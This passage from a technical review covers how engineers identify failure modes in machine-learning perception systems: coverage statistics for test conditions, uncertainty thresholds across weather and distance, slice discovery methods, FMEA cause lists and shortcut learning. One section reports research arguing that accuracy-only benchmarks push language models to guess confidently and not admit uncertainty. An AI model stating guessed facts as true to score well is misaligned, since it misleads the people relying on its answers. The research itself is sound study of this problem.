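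A self-driving program was also given faulty images in a simulator. Even when every image was completely black, the car finished some of the straight routes because it kept going straight and nothing was in the way.

### How many scenes a list of conditions requires

Suppose an engineer describes the operating domain with eight factors, such as lighting, weather and degree of occlusion, and gives each factor four levels. There are then 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations of levels, and each needs enough test scenes to support a claim about the model's error rate under those conditions.

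If a detector's true error rate is 1%, the chance that it gets through *n* independent scenes without an error is 0.99ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the engineer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So 299 scenes without an error are enough for one combination. All 65,536 combinations need about 19.6 million scenes, plus more for any combination with an error in its first 299.

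A common way to reduce this number is pairwise coverage, which requires only that every pair of values from different factors occur together. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 448 in total. Each scene covers 28 of these, one for each pair of factors, so the engineer needs at least 16 × 299, or 4,784, scenes.

These 4,784 scenes can include at most 7.3% of the complete combinations. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians only when it is dark, the road is wet and the person's legs are hidden. A test plan can include each pair of these conditions but never all three together. Any three factors have 64 triples of values, and a plan can include every pair of values with only 16 of those triples. If the engineer spreads the 4,784 scenes evenly over the 64 triples, each gets about 75 scenes. If the detector makes no errors in those 75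 scenes, the test shows only that its error rate for that triple is below about 4%.

The claim for each pair also applies only to the mix of other conditions in its 299 scenes, so a result for "night and rain" gives little information about hidden pedestrians if nearly all the people in those scenes are in full view. If the true error rate were 1% for every pair, about 22 of the 448 would pass by chance. To be 95% confident in all 448 claims together, the engineer can divide the 5% chance of a false pass by 448, which raises the requirement from 299 scenes per pair to 906 and the minimum total to 14,496.

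### Whether a target met in one condition holds in another

Engineers could avoid much of this testing if a result from one condition also applied to others. Patel and Jung (2026) investigated whether it does in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, using a detector that finds cars in LiDAR data, the three-dimensional points that a laser scanner records.

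The detector combines four separately trained networks. One measure of uncertainty is how much the networks' estimates of a car's position and size differ, and a second is how low their confidence is that a car is present. The system rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames.

Patel and Jung chose a threshold that met the limit in one condition and then used it unchanged in another. They tested statistically whether the detector still met the limit there, and the result could be yes, no or inconclusive. They compared near with far distances, clear weather with rain, and the public datasets KITTI and nuScenes. They ran each comparison in both directions and on five random splits of the data. Changing the dataset also meant changing the detector, so that comparison served only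 as a control.

At a limit of 1%, changing the weather never led to a proven violation. Changing the distance did in some of the five divisions, and moving from nuScenes to KITTI did in all five for the measure based on position and size. At a looser limit of 10%, thresholds chosen at near distance broke the limit at far distance, and thresholds chosen in clear weather broke it in rain, each in at least four divisions for at least one of the two measures. In one such case, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. Thresholds chosen in the harder condition always met the 10% limit in the easier one.

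A standard summary score would not have revealed the problem in rain. This score, which measures how well the uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones, was slightly higher in rain (0.856) than in clear weather (0.844). But wrong detections were more common in rain and were spread differently over the frames.

With the share of wrong detections limited to 1%, the thresholds that still met this target after a change of condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A system can meet such a target by reporting very few cars, but it then misses most of the traffic. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target on missed objects.

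All these results are based on counting each frame as an independent trial, but successive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same position. When the researchers counted each recording as one trial instead, the number of conclusive results fell from 168 out of 240 to 5. All five showed that the detector met the 10% limit, so none of the violations was still proven.

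The nuScenes validation set has too few recordings to prove more. It has 150, of which only 24 are from rainy days. At the 1% limit, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 independent recordings without an error, and testing it takes 368 more. The frame-level results are a good reason not to assume that a target met in clear weather is also met in rain, but they don't prove that it is missed there. The 4,784 scenes for pairwise coverage are also harder to collect if each has to come from a separate recording.

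### Unnamed factors and variation within a condition

An advance list can omit a factor because nobody thought of it. Molloy and McDermid describe a Tesla whose perception system mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. Few analysts would have thought to list a low moon over the road before this happened. More testing of the listed conditions wouldn't reveal the omission, since an engineer could run all 19.6 million scenes without a moon in any of them.

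Zendel and colleagues don't regard their checklist as final, and it had grown to more than 1,000 entries by the time of WildDash. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can't foresee every situation a vehicle will meet, whether or not it uses AI. It concludes that manufacturers must keep monitoring vehicles on the road and be ready to ground the fleet in severe cases.

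WildDash partly tests how a model handles unexpected inputs. Its test set has 15 images for which the model should indicate that it can't give a reliable answer, including an aquarium, an anthill and an upside-down street scene. The model's confidence was clearly lower on altered and irrelevant images than on normal ones, so a system could use low confidence as a warning, although this would miss wrong answers given with high confidence.

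A list can also be incomplete because one of its conditions covers very different images. Ceccarelli and Secci simulated rain on the lens with five different patterns of drops. One detector's average precision was 87 with the least harmful pattern and 21 with the worst, although all five belong in the row "rain on lens". WildDash's group for fog, rain and snow had the same problem. Its overall impact was only 0.03, but performance varied so much within the group that Zendel and colleagues planned to split it in two. In the LiDAR study, the label "rain" didn't distinguish falling rain from a wet road.

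An average can hide such differences. The 3% error rate at night in the earlier example could be an average of 1% on lit streets, which make up four fifths of the night images, and 11% on unlit roads. A team that recorded all its night images in a well-lit city centre would measure 1%.

Splitting "night" into lit and unlit roads would solve that problem, but every split requires more testing. With five levels per factor instead of four, the eight factors have 390,625 complete combinations and 700 pairs of values. Before the engineers have seen any of the model's errors, they also have little basis for deciding which conditions to split.

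## Failure modes defined by input conditions found in a model's errors

Once a trained model has made errors on labelled test images, engineers can look for conditions that the errors share. Slice discovery methods automate this search by looking for slices on which the model does worse than average. A slice is a subset of inputs that share a property, such as images of unlit roads. The test images have to come from outside the training set, because a deep network usually fits its training data almost perfectly, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out.

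Input conditions that make a model fail are easiest to find when the properties of every example are recorded in a table. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a tool that tries single properties first and then combinations. On census records, it found that a model predicting income did worse on married people. Photographs rarely come with such a table. For example, whether each pedestrian's legs are hidden usually isn't recorded. So most methods for images look for clusters of similar images first and name the shared property afterwards.

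### How Domino finds and names a slice

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, present a method with three steps. It needs the model's outputs but not its weights.

Domino first uses a separate network to convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. For everyday photographs, this network is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP also converts text into embeddings, and the embedding of a photograph of a dark street is close to that of the words "a dark street".

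In the second step, Domino sorts the images into 25 clusters. Each cluster *j* has a size, a typical range of embeddings *z*, a mix of correct labels *y* and a mix of model predictions *ŷ*. The fitting procedure looks for the clusters that maximise this sum over all images *i*:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the image's appearance. Suppose a classifier misses a pedestrian at dusk, and the image could belong to either of two equally large clusters. The classifier misses 10% of the pedestrians in cluster A, which is mostly daylight, and 50% of those in cluster B, which is mostly dark. The image's embedding fits A twice as well as B. The odds are then 2 to 1 in favour of A with γ = 0, 2.5 to 1 in favour of B with γ = 1, and almost five million to 1 in favour of B with γ = 10.

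A high γ therefore produces clusters full of one kind of error, though the images may have little in common, while a low γ produces clusters of similar images on which the model may perform well. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 and advise users to lower it if the clusters seem incoherent.

Domino then returns the clusters in which the predictions differ most from the correct labels. If 90% of a cluster's images contain a pedestrian but the classifier reports one in only 30%, the difference is 0.6 for each of the two classes (pedestrian and no pedestrian), or 1.2 in total. Misses and false alarms in the same cluster partly cancel out in this total. Domino makes such mixtures less likely by starting the fitting from clusters that each consist almost entirely of images with one combination of label and prediction.

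The third step describes each slice in words. Domino averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. For a slice of pedestrians in the dark, this removes what all pedestrians share and leaves the darkness. Domino then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches what is left. For one collection of photographs, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of 10,000 common English words.

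The user must choose the embedding, the number of clusters, how many to return, γ and the list of phrases, and each choice can change the worksheet's rows. If the embedding barely captures a property such as motion blur, the clusters won't separate blurred images from sharp ones. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so for chest images Eyuboglu and colleagues trained embeddings on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

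### Regions with a consistent error

*Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018) presents an earlier method that identifies failure modes without describing them in words. It treats a failure mode as a region of input space in which a model makes a consistent error. The main example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network classified 99.05% of clean test images correctly, but only about 41% after the researchers randomly flipped a quarter of the pixels.

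They found the regions with an algorithm called Mapper, which divides the images into overlapping bands according to chosen quantities, here including the correct digit and the probability that the network gave it. Mapper then clusters similar images within each band and links clusters that share images. The researchers looked for groups of closely linked clusters with errors of similar size. They kept about 40 groups in each run, including three in which the network mostly read a 5 as an 8.

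Because all the images in a group had the same correct digit, the researchers could use the groups to correct the network's answers. They trained a simple classifier to recognise new images belonging to each group. When an image matched a group of 5s, for example, they replaced the network's answer with "5". This raised accuracy on newly corrupted images from 41.14% to 60.47%.

That gain may be inflated, because the new images were the same 10,000 digits with fresh noise. In a second test, on held-out images that were about half clean, accuracy rose from 69.40% to 75.83%. If the whole gain came from the noisy half, accuracy on those images rose by about 13 points, compared with 19 in the first test.

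The method also works for numerical outputs. A model of steel furnaces predicted temperatures that were almost 100 °C too high in some regions and almost 100 °C too low in others. Subtracting each region's average error improved the predictions. A high error rate alone would not allow this correction. For example, if a detector misses half the pedestrians in a region that also contains many empty scenes, always reporting a pedestrian there would replace the misses with false alarms.

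### How many planted weaknesses the early methods found

To test a discovery method, researchers need a model whose weak slices they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one known weak slice. Some slices were rare in the training data and some had many wrong labels. In others, the correct class usually appeared with another feature, as collapsed lungs do with the chest drains used to treat them.

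Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It generally did worst on rare slices, because they contain few examples to cluster.

A much simpler method, sorting images by correct class and predicted class, did better than Domino on slices of everyday photographs that involved a correlated feature. This sorting gives the same groups as a list of output errors. If nearly all the birds in the training photographs appear against the sky, for example, the false reports of birds will mostly be pictures of empty sky, and an engineer can find the slice by looking through them.

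Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, planted weaknesses in image classifiers by mislabelling every training image that had a certain combination of features. In synthetic images of simple shapes, four discovery methods found between 43% and 88% of the weaknesses. In real photographs they found between 9% and 48%, even under looser criteria for a match. The share found by one of the methods, Domino, fell from 64% to 38%. The methods also found a smaller share when a model had several weaknesses, often because they merged two or more into one slice.

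### Recovery in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods recover more of the planted slices. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with networks that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "lake background", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It clusters the misclassified images by the concepts that contributed most to the errors.

They tested it on four datasets, each with two known weak slices. The first score below is the share of a found slice's ten most typical images that belong to the matching known slice. The second is the share of all the found slice's images that do.

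| Dataset | Known weak slices | Domino: top ten | CB-SLICE: top ten | Domino: whole slice | CB-SLICE: whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | Pairs of 1s that aren't red, pairs of 2s | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

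Part of the advantage probably comes from clustering only the errors, as Konforti and colleagues suggest. Weak slices make up a larger share of the errors than of all images, so even a random group of errors would score better than a random group of images. The method also requires this special type of network and labels for all the concepts.

The scores depend heavily on the test images. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a perfect top-ten score for Domino on Waterbirds, whereas Konforti and colleagues report scores between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the network. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where land birds on water are rare.

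Zhang and colleagues also built a harder benchmark of real errors that object detectors and a segmentation model made on about 12,000 images. Three researchers examined the errors and defined 42 weak slices, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual errors to these slices.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method in which a language model first suggests conditions that might cause errors. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition, and the method keeps a condition if errors become more frequent as the score rises. On the detection slices, the method's top-ten score was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method, HiBug2. Zhang and colleagues' method did better on missed objects (0.79) than on false detections (0.64).

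Most of this success came from conditions the language model suggested from a description of the task. On their own, those conditions scored 0.62, while conditions derived from image captions scored 0.21. An engineer with a good list of conditions written in advance, like those in the previous section, might therefore find many of the same slices by testing each entry against the model's errors.

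### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice

A group of images becomes a usable row only when someone has described it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of images from Domino, groups from PlaneSpot (the method of Plumb and colleagues), and random selections of errors. For each group, the students described the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly.

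The researchers then collected more images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The share of correct descriptions was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant.

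Descriptions that matched most of the images in a slice were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Three students described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two methods. One description they agreed on was "broccoli on pizza".

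Plumb and colleagues give an example of how a coherent slice can mislead. Suppose a model correctly classifies 180 of 200 photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the 20 it misclassified. Since all 20 show zebras with people, an engineer might conclude that the model always fails on such photographs, when it fails on 10% of them.

To avoid this mistake, the engineer has to measure the error rate on all images that fit the description, including those the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovered slices as hypotheses and offers a separate tool that collects all examples matching a description.

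### False findings from searching many slices

A model can appear weak on a slice by chance, even when the slice includes every matching image. Chung and colleagues calculate that eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm if each test has a 5% chance of one. Slice discovery can involve thousands of tests. For example, HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of properties on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

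Suppose a model has a 10% error rate everywhere, and each of the 3,666 combinations contains 20 images. The chance of five or more errors in a given combination is about 4.3%, so five errors would be significant in a single test at the 5% level. About 158 combinations would then appear weak, even though the model's underlying error rate is the same for all of them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, as was done for the 448 pairs of conditions. A combination would then need at least 10 errors in its 20 images to be flagged. But the correction also misses real weaknesses. A combination with a true error rate of 30%, three times the average, would have only about a 5% chance of being flagged.

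*SubROC* (2025) searches for slices in one part of the data and tests the candidates on the rest, so the correction has to cover only the candidates. If the engineer tests ten candidates with 20 new images each, a candidate needs seven errors to pass. The slice with a true error rate of 30% now has about a 39% chance of passing, but splitting the data leaves fewer examples of any rare condition in each part.

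Chung and colleagues use a different correction, alpha-investing, which doesn't require knowing the number of tests in advance and so suits a tool whose users keep adjusting the search. The analyst starts with a fixed allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and adds to it with each statistically significant result.

Long descriptions need particular caution. In one set of language-model tests in *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a slice defined by two properties had an error rate of 88%, and adding a third property to the definition raised the rate to 95%. A search for the highest error rate would select the longer description, but the increase doesn't show that the third property contributes to the errors. *Measurement Under Selection* presents such slices only as candidates.

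### Clusters without a describable condition

Some clusters of errors share no input condition that can be named. Chung and colleagues point out that images or records can be close together overall and still vary widely in each individual property. Other clusters contain unrelated errors. Partly for this reason, Konforti and colleagues rank their slices, putting first the ones in which similar images get the same wrong answer.

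Domino's descriptions alone don't reveal this problem, because the method always returns the best-matching phrase, even if none fits. The right condition may also be missing from the list of candidate phrases. For example, a list of single words can't distinguish a bicycle behind a person from a person behind a bicycle.

An engineer can use an unnamed cluster to correct the model, as Carlsson and colleagues did, or to trigger a warning when a new image falls inside it. But without a name for the cluster, the engineer can't ask a test driver to record more examples of it or exclude it from the operating domain.

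### Why recovery rates don't measure completeness

A recovery rate is the share of known weak slices that a method finds. It does not measure how well the method covers errors outside those slices, which a complete list of failure modes would also have to cover. Suppose a detector misses 100 pedestrians, 30 of them in two planted slices. A method that finds both slices has a recovery rate of 100%, even if its list covers none of the other 70 misses.

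After defining the 42 slices in their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues replaced every model output outside them with the correct answer. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it removes the errors that would show whether a list is incomplete.

Without a full list of a model's true weaknesses, researchers also can't tell whether an unexpected slice is a false finding or a new discovery. Plumb and colleagues calculated that 2% to 9% of the slices found on the synthetic images were false. They couldn't do this for the photographs, because the models probably had weaknesses that nobody had planted. Konforti and colleagues found one such weakness in their digit-adding network, which often misread a 3 on the right as a 2. They could judge slices like this only by inspecting them.

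Planted weaknesses may also differ from natural ones. Plumb and colleagues planted theirs by using wrong labels, and they leave open whether natural weaknesses are equally easy to find. On photographs, their models learned all the intended weaknesses in only 65 of 90 settings.

An engineer can measure coverage more directly by collecting new recordings and counting how many of the model's errors on them fit at least one of the rows already described. The result applies only to conditions that occur in the recordings. If a condition appears in one image in 10,000, a set of 5,000 independent images has a 61% chance of containing no example. Slice discovery can reveal a condition missing from a list written in advance, such as a low moon, but only if the test images include enough low moons to form a cluster.

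## Failure modes defined by causes listed from data, training and known weaknesses

Slice discovery can begin only after a trained model has made errors, but engineers can list possible internal causes before they examine a particular network, because many problems with data and training recur across projects. They then need to test that network to find out which of the causes operate in it.

### Fourteen safety concerns in four groups

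Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch list fourteen safety concerns for networks that perceive the road, grouped by where each problem comes from.

| Group | Concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Operating domain too complex to specify | No description covers every colour and texture at an intersection |
| Open world | Insufficient coverage of the domain | Rare objects hardly appear in the data |
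| Open world | Change over time | Electric scooters appear on the roads |
| Data | Leakage between datasets | Training and test sets contain nearly identical images |
| Data | Poor labels | Annotators give objects the wrong class |
| Data | Bias | The data contain far fewer wheelchair users than walkers |
| Data | Domain mismatch | The training images come from a different camera |
| Network | Side effects of design choices | Extra training on rare cases worsens results on common ones |
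| Network | Unreliable uncertainty estimates | The network gives a wrong answer with high confidence |
| Network | Brittleness | A slight change in the image changes the answer |
| Network | Incomprehensibility | Engineers can't tell how the network reached its answer |
| Evaluation | Mismatch of intention, specification and implementation | The trained network has properties that nobody intended |
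| Evaluation | Metrics that ignore safety | A missed pedestrian counts the same near the car as far away |
| Evaluation | Unknown behaviour in rare cases | The test set has too few rare cases to judge |

Brittleness is an example of a concern that can lead to an output error. A brittle sign detector may work well for months until someone places a patch with a pattern designed to mislead neural networks beside a stop sign. The patch is the triggering condition. The detector misses the sign, and the car may not stop. Brittleness can also cause a different output error, in which the detector repeatedly loses and finds the same object in successive video frames although the scene has barely changed.

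### Development steps that can fail

Manufacturers use a version of the worksheet called process FMEA to analyse how they make a product. Each row covers a production step, and the failure mode is that step done badly. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving vehicle company Torc, apply this method to machine learning in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025).

They divide development into eleven steps. A team requests, collects, ingests, validates and preprocesses the data, then trains, tunes, analyses, deploys and validates the model, and analyses feedback from its use. They describe three to six possible failures for each step, 37 in all, and suggest mitigations. For example, data may arrive so late that the model trains on images from the wrong season, or a team may validate the model on data derived from its training set.

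They also provide a worksheet template with these entries filled in. Two of its rows, slightly shortened here, concern preprocessing, in which a team cleans the data and converts them into a form suitable for training.

| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient data processing | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce biases | Standardise data cleaning |
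| Incorrect | Insufficient data preprocessing | Incorrect scaling, which can distort relationships in the data | Automate feature engineering |

The analyst applies a guide word to the step, names the resulting failure, looks for a cause and then records an established practice that counters it. Suppose two cameras supply the training images, one with brightness values up to 255 and the other with values up to 4,095. If a program divides all the values by 4,095 to bring them between 0 and 1, the first camera's values will not exceed about 0.06, and the detector will train on almost black images from that camera. Automating feature engineering, which means choosing and computing the model's inputs, would not help here if the automated program made the same division, so a team still has to check that the suggested control fits its case.

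The two failure modes are practically identical, and the useful information is in the cause column. In the paper's main text, Schmitt and colleagues call the same two causes "potential failures". Whether something is labelled a cause or a failure depends on the level of analysis, as it did for the seized valve stem.

### Process FMEA and design FMEA

The template lists "insufficient data preprocessing" under the heading "Potential Failure Mode of the ML Model of Interest", but it is a failure of the development process, since a model doesn't preprocess its own training data. A design FMEA, which analyzes the finished product, has different rows.

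| Analysis | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Process FMEA of the valve | Worker coats the stem too thinly | Stem may corrode and seize |
| Design FMEA of the valve | Valve stays closed | Motor overheats |
| Process FMEA of the detector | Annotators leave half-hidden people unlabelled | Detector may learn to ignore them |
| Design FMEA of the detector | Detector misses a half-hidden pedestrian | Car does not brake |

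The classification FMEA of Salay, Angus and Czarnecki is a design FMEA in this sense, because it starts from the finished model's misclassifications.

The ratings are harder to assign to training steps than to factory steps. A factory repeats each step thousands of times, so an engineer can count, for example, three thin coatings per 1,000 valves. A team may train only a few versions of a detector in a year, which is too few to estimate how often a step goes wrong. A labelling mistake also affects every car that runs the detector, whereas a thin coating weakens only one valve. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) introduces separate criteria for severity, occurrence and detection because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning.

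### Five limitations, one of which causes no errors

A list of causes can also start from the general weaknesses of trained networks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) takes five of these weaknesses from an earlier taxonomy and assigns each a hazard for a self-driving car.

| Limitation | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
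| Lack of generalisation | Unreliable on data unlike the training data | Car hits an object that the network failed to detect |
| Lack of efficiency | Heavy demand for computing power | Car brakes or steers too late |
| Lack of explainability | Developers can't follow how the network reaches its outputs | Failure modes stay hidden |
| Lack of plausibility | Confident outputs that defy physics, such as a floating pedestrian | Car reacts to an obstacle that isn't there |
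| Lack of robustness | Small or malicious changes to the input cause errors | Car crashes after a misclassification |

They also assess how an attacker could exploit each limitation, and rate the risk highest for generalisation and robustness. These ratings are their own judgement and are not based on accident data.

Lack of explainability doesn't belong in the failure-mode column. Suppose two detectors return the same output for every image, but engineers can follow the reasoning of only one. Both miss the same pedestrians, so the lack of explainability adds no errors. Pavlitska and colleagues themselves describe it as "not directly hazardous". In their attack scenario, a manipulated input causes the misclassification, and the lack of explainability only makes the error harder to trace.

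A neural network's opacity fits most naturally in the worksheet's detection rating. If a missed pedestrian has a severity of 5, an occurrence of 2 and a detection rating of 2, the risk priority number is 20. If engineers raise the detection rating to 4 because they can't inspect the network's reasoning, the number doubles to 40, even though the detector is no worse.

Several of the fourteen safety concerns also hide errors without causing them. Leakage of training data into the test set is one example. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in new images but none in images that nearly duplicate its training data. If 30% of the test images are such duplicates, the measured miss rate is 7%. Listing these concerns is still useful, because a team that believes the 7% figure may release a detector that it would otherwise have improved.

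### A cause in the training objective

A team can carry out every step as planned and still get errors because of the training objective. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of cross-entropy, a standard objective for classifiers, which doesn't account for how dangerous a wrong answer is. It applies the same penalty rule to mistaking a person for road as to mistaking a bus for a truck, although the first mistake is much more dangerous.

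*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a more detailed argument about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of texts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from a text that mentions it. But in the texts a date usually follows the words "was born on", so a model that imitates them well will also supply a date for people it has no information about. Wrong dates like these therefore arise even if every training text is true.

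The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many others don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues use this to prove a lower limit on the error rate for facts without a pattern, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them whose fact appears only once. *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, is the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training data, and is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays, if *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and δ is zero, the model will be wrong at least 18% of the time (0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015).

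Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product despite this limit. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a false birthday, and later training could teach a model to give that answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 × 9, or −8 points. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

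OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models whose ranking depends on how errors are scored. On a test of factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and gave no specific answer to the other 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first. If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. The comparison confirms that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it doesn't show that they made o4-mini guess, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

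Both parts of the argument have some support. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models respond to questions about invented concepts much as they do to questions about rare ones, which would be expected if they guess where training data are thin. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar incentive in training based on human ratings, since raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

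Some false statements have causes other than guessing about missing facts. Over ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains 2 or 3 Ds, although the correct count, 1, can be read from the word itself. Kalai and colleagues attribute this error mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task, because it receives words as fragments of several letters. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out letter by letter before answering and counts correctly. A list of output errors would put the miscount and a wrong guess about a missing fact in the same row, "states something false", even though their causes differ.

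### Why no list of causes is known to be complete

The existing lists contain only broad entries that might include this incentive. Abrecht and colleagues list "metrics that ignore safety", and Schmitt and colleagues list over-reliance on a single metric. When an attendee asked about hallucination at Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), the reply explained how to trace an error back to a development step but did not name a row for hallucination.

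Pavlitska and colleagues note that there is no common taxonomy of network limitations. They compare lists from two international standards documents, ISO PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. Each list has six entries, and only generalisation and robustness appear in both. Abrecht and colleagues mention another list with four entries. Their own list grew from nine entries in its 2020 version to fourteen. They kept six, split the other three into six and added two, so only two of the five additional entries are new causes.

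The process list also had gaps. In 2026, Schmitt and colleagues added a stage for defining the problem and another for constructing the correct answers or reward signals used in training. The original eleven steps did not include a separate one for labelling, although at the Torc event one of the method's developers had used systematic annotation errors as an example of what the method could uncover.

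Merging the lists would not solve the problem, because their entries also differ in level. "Poor labels" refers to a problem that arose before training. "Lack of plausibility" describes the output, and a floating pedestrian is already listed among the output errors as a false detection. "Lack of generalisation" nearly restates that the network makes errors on new inputs, so it explains very little about why the network missed a pedestrian on an unfamiliar road.

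Even a list that covered every development step might not cover every error. Abrecht and colleagues point out that two networks can perform equally well on the training measure and still have completely different weaknesses, which casts doubt on Schmitt's claim at the Torc event that a good process will give a good model. Suppose a team trains a detector twice on the same images, changing only the random starting weights, and one version learns to rely on visible legs while the other uses the whole outline. Both versions have the same process worksheet, so it can't show that only one of them misses people behind parked cars.

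Some errors may not result from a badly done development step. A pedestrian may be so heavily hidden in a camera image that no network could recognise them, however well the team collected and labelled its data. An engineer can always list such a miss under "insufficient data", but a category that fits any error is no more informative than "other".

A step can also go wrong without causing output errors. Abrecht and colleagues mention that a few wrong labels can even help a network handle new images. The number of failed steps is therefore a poor guide to the number of output errors.

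### Use across projects and teams

The main argument for these lists is that teams can reuse them. Abrecht and colleagues argue that the concerns apply to any network that perceives the road, although mitigations and their tests usually depend on the particular system. A German research project, "Safe AI for Automated Driving", used the original nine concerns to structure its safety argument and develop mitigations. A new project can start with the fourteen before recording any images.

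Reuse has limits because companies develop their models differently. Schmitt and colleagues published their template openly so others could adapt it, and they intend it as one part of a wider safety process. At the Torc event, Bodo Seifert, a co-developer from the testing company TÜV Rheinland, said the template was no "silver bullet" for unknown conditions.

The lists also help divide the work. Data engineers can check for leakage and poor labels, machine-learning engineers can justify the training objective, and test engineers can look for rare cases missing from the test set. A row such as "misses a pedestrian" could involve all three groups. Schmitt said developers and safety assessors often misunderstand each other, and the worksheet gives them a common vocabulary. For example, an assessor who doesn't know how the network works can still ask who checked the labels and what they found.

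## Failure modes defined by causes tested in the trained model

Researchers have studied shortcuts, such as the pedestrian detector's reliance on visible legs, more thoroughly than most other internal causes that a team can test for in a trained network. Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave a widely cited account of shortcut learning in 2020. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) mentions models that use grass to recognise sheep, or a surgeon's pen marks on the skin to recognise cancer. These correlations are spurious, so a model that relies on one scores well on test images that contain the same feature and badly on images that don't.

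Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that if two features reduce the training error equally well, the training procedure provides no basis for choosing between them. If a medical device appears in every training X-ray of a diseased lung and in no others, a network can take the shortcut of detecting the device and still get every training example right.

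To show that a network uses a shortcut, an engineer needs evidence that its output depends on the shortcut feature. A correlation between that feature and the label in the training data shows only that the shortcut was available. A higher error rate on images without the feature is stronger evidence, but it can have other explanations. The most direct test is to change the feature, keep the rest of the image the same and see whether the output changes.

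### The gap between X-rays with and without a drain

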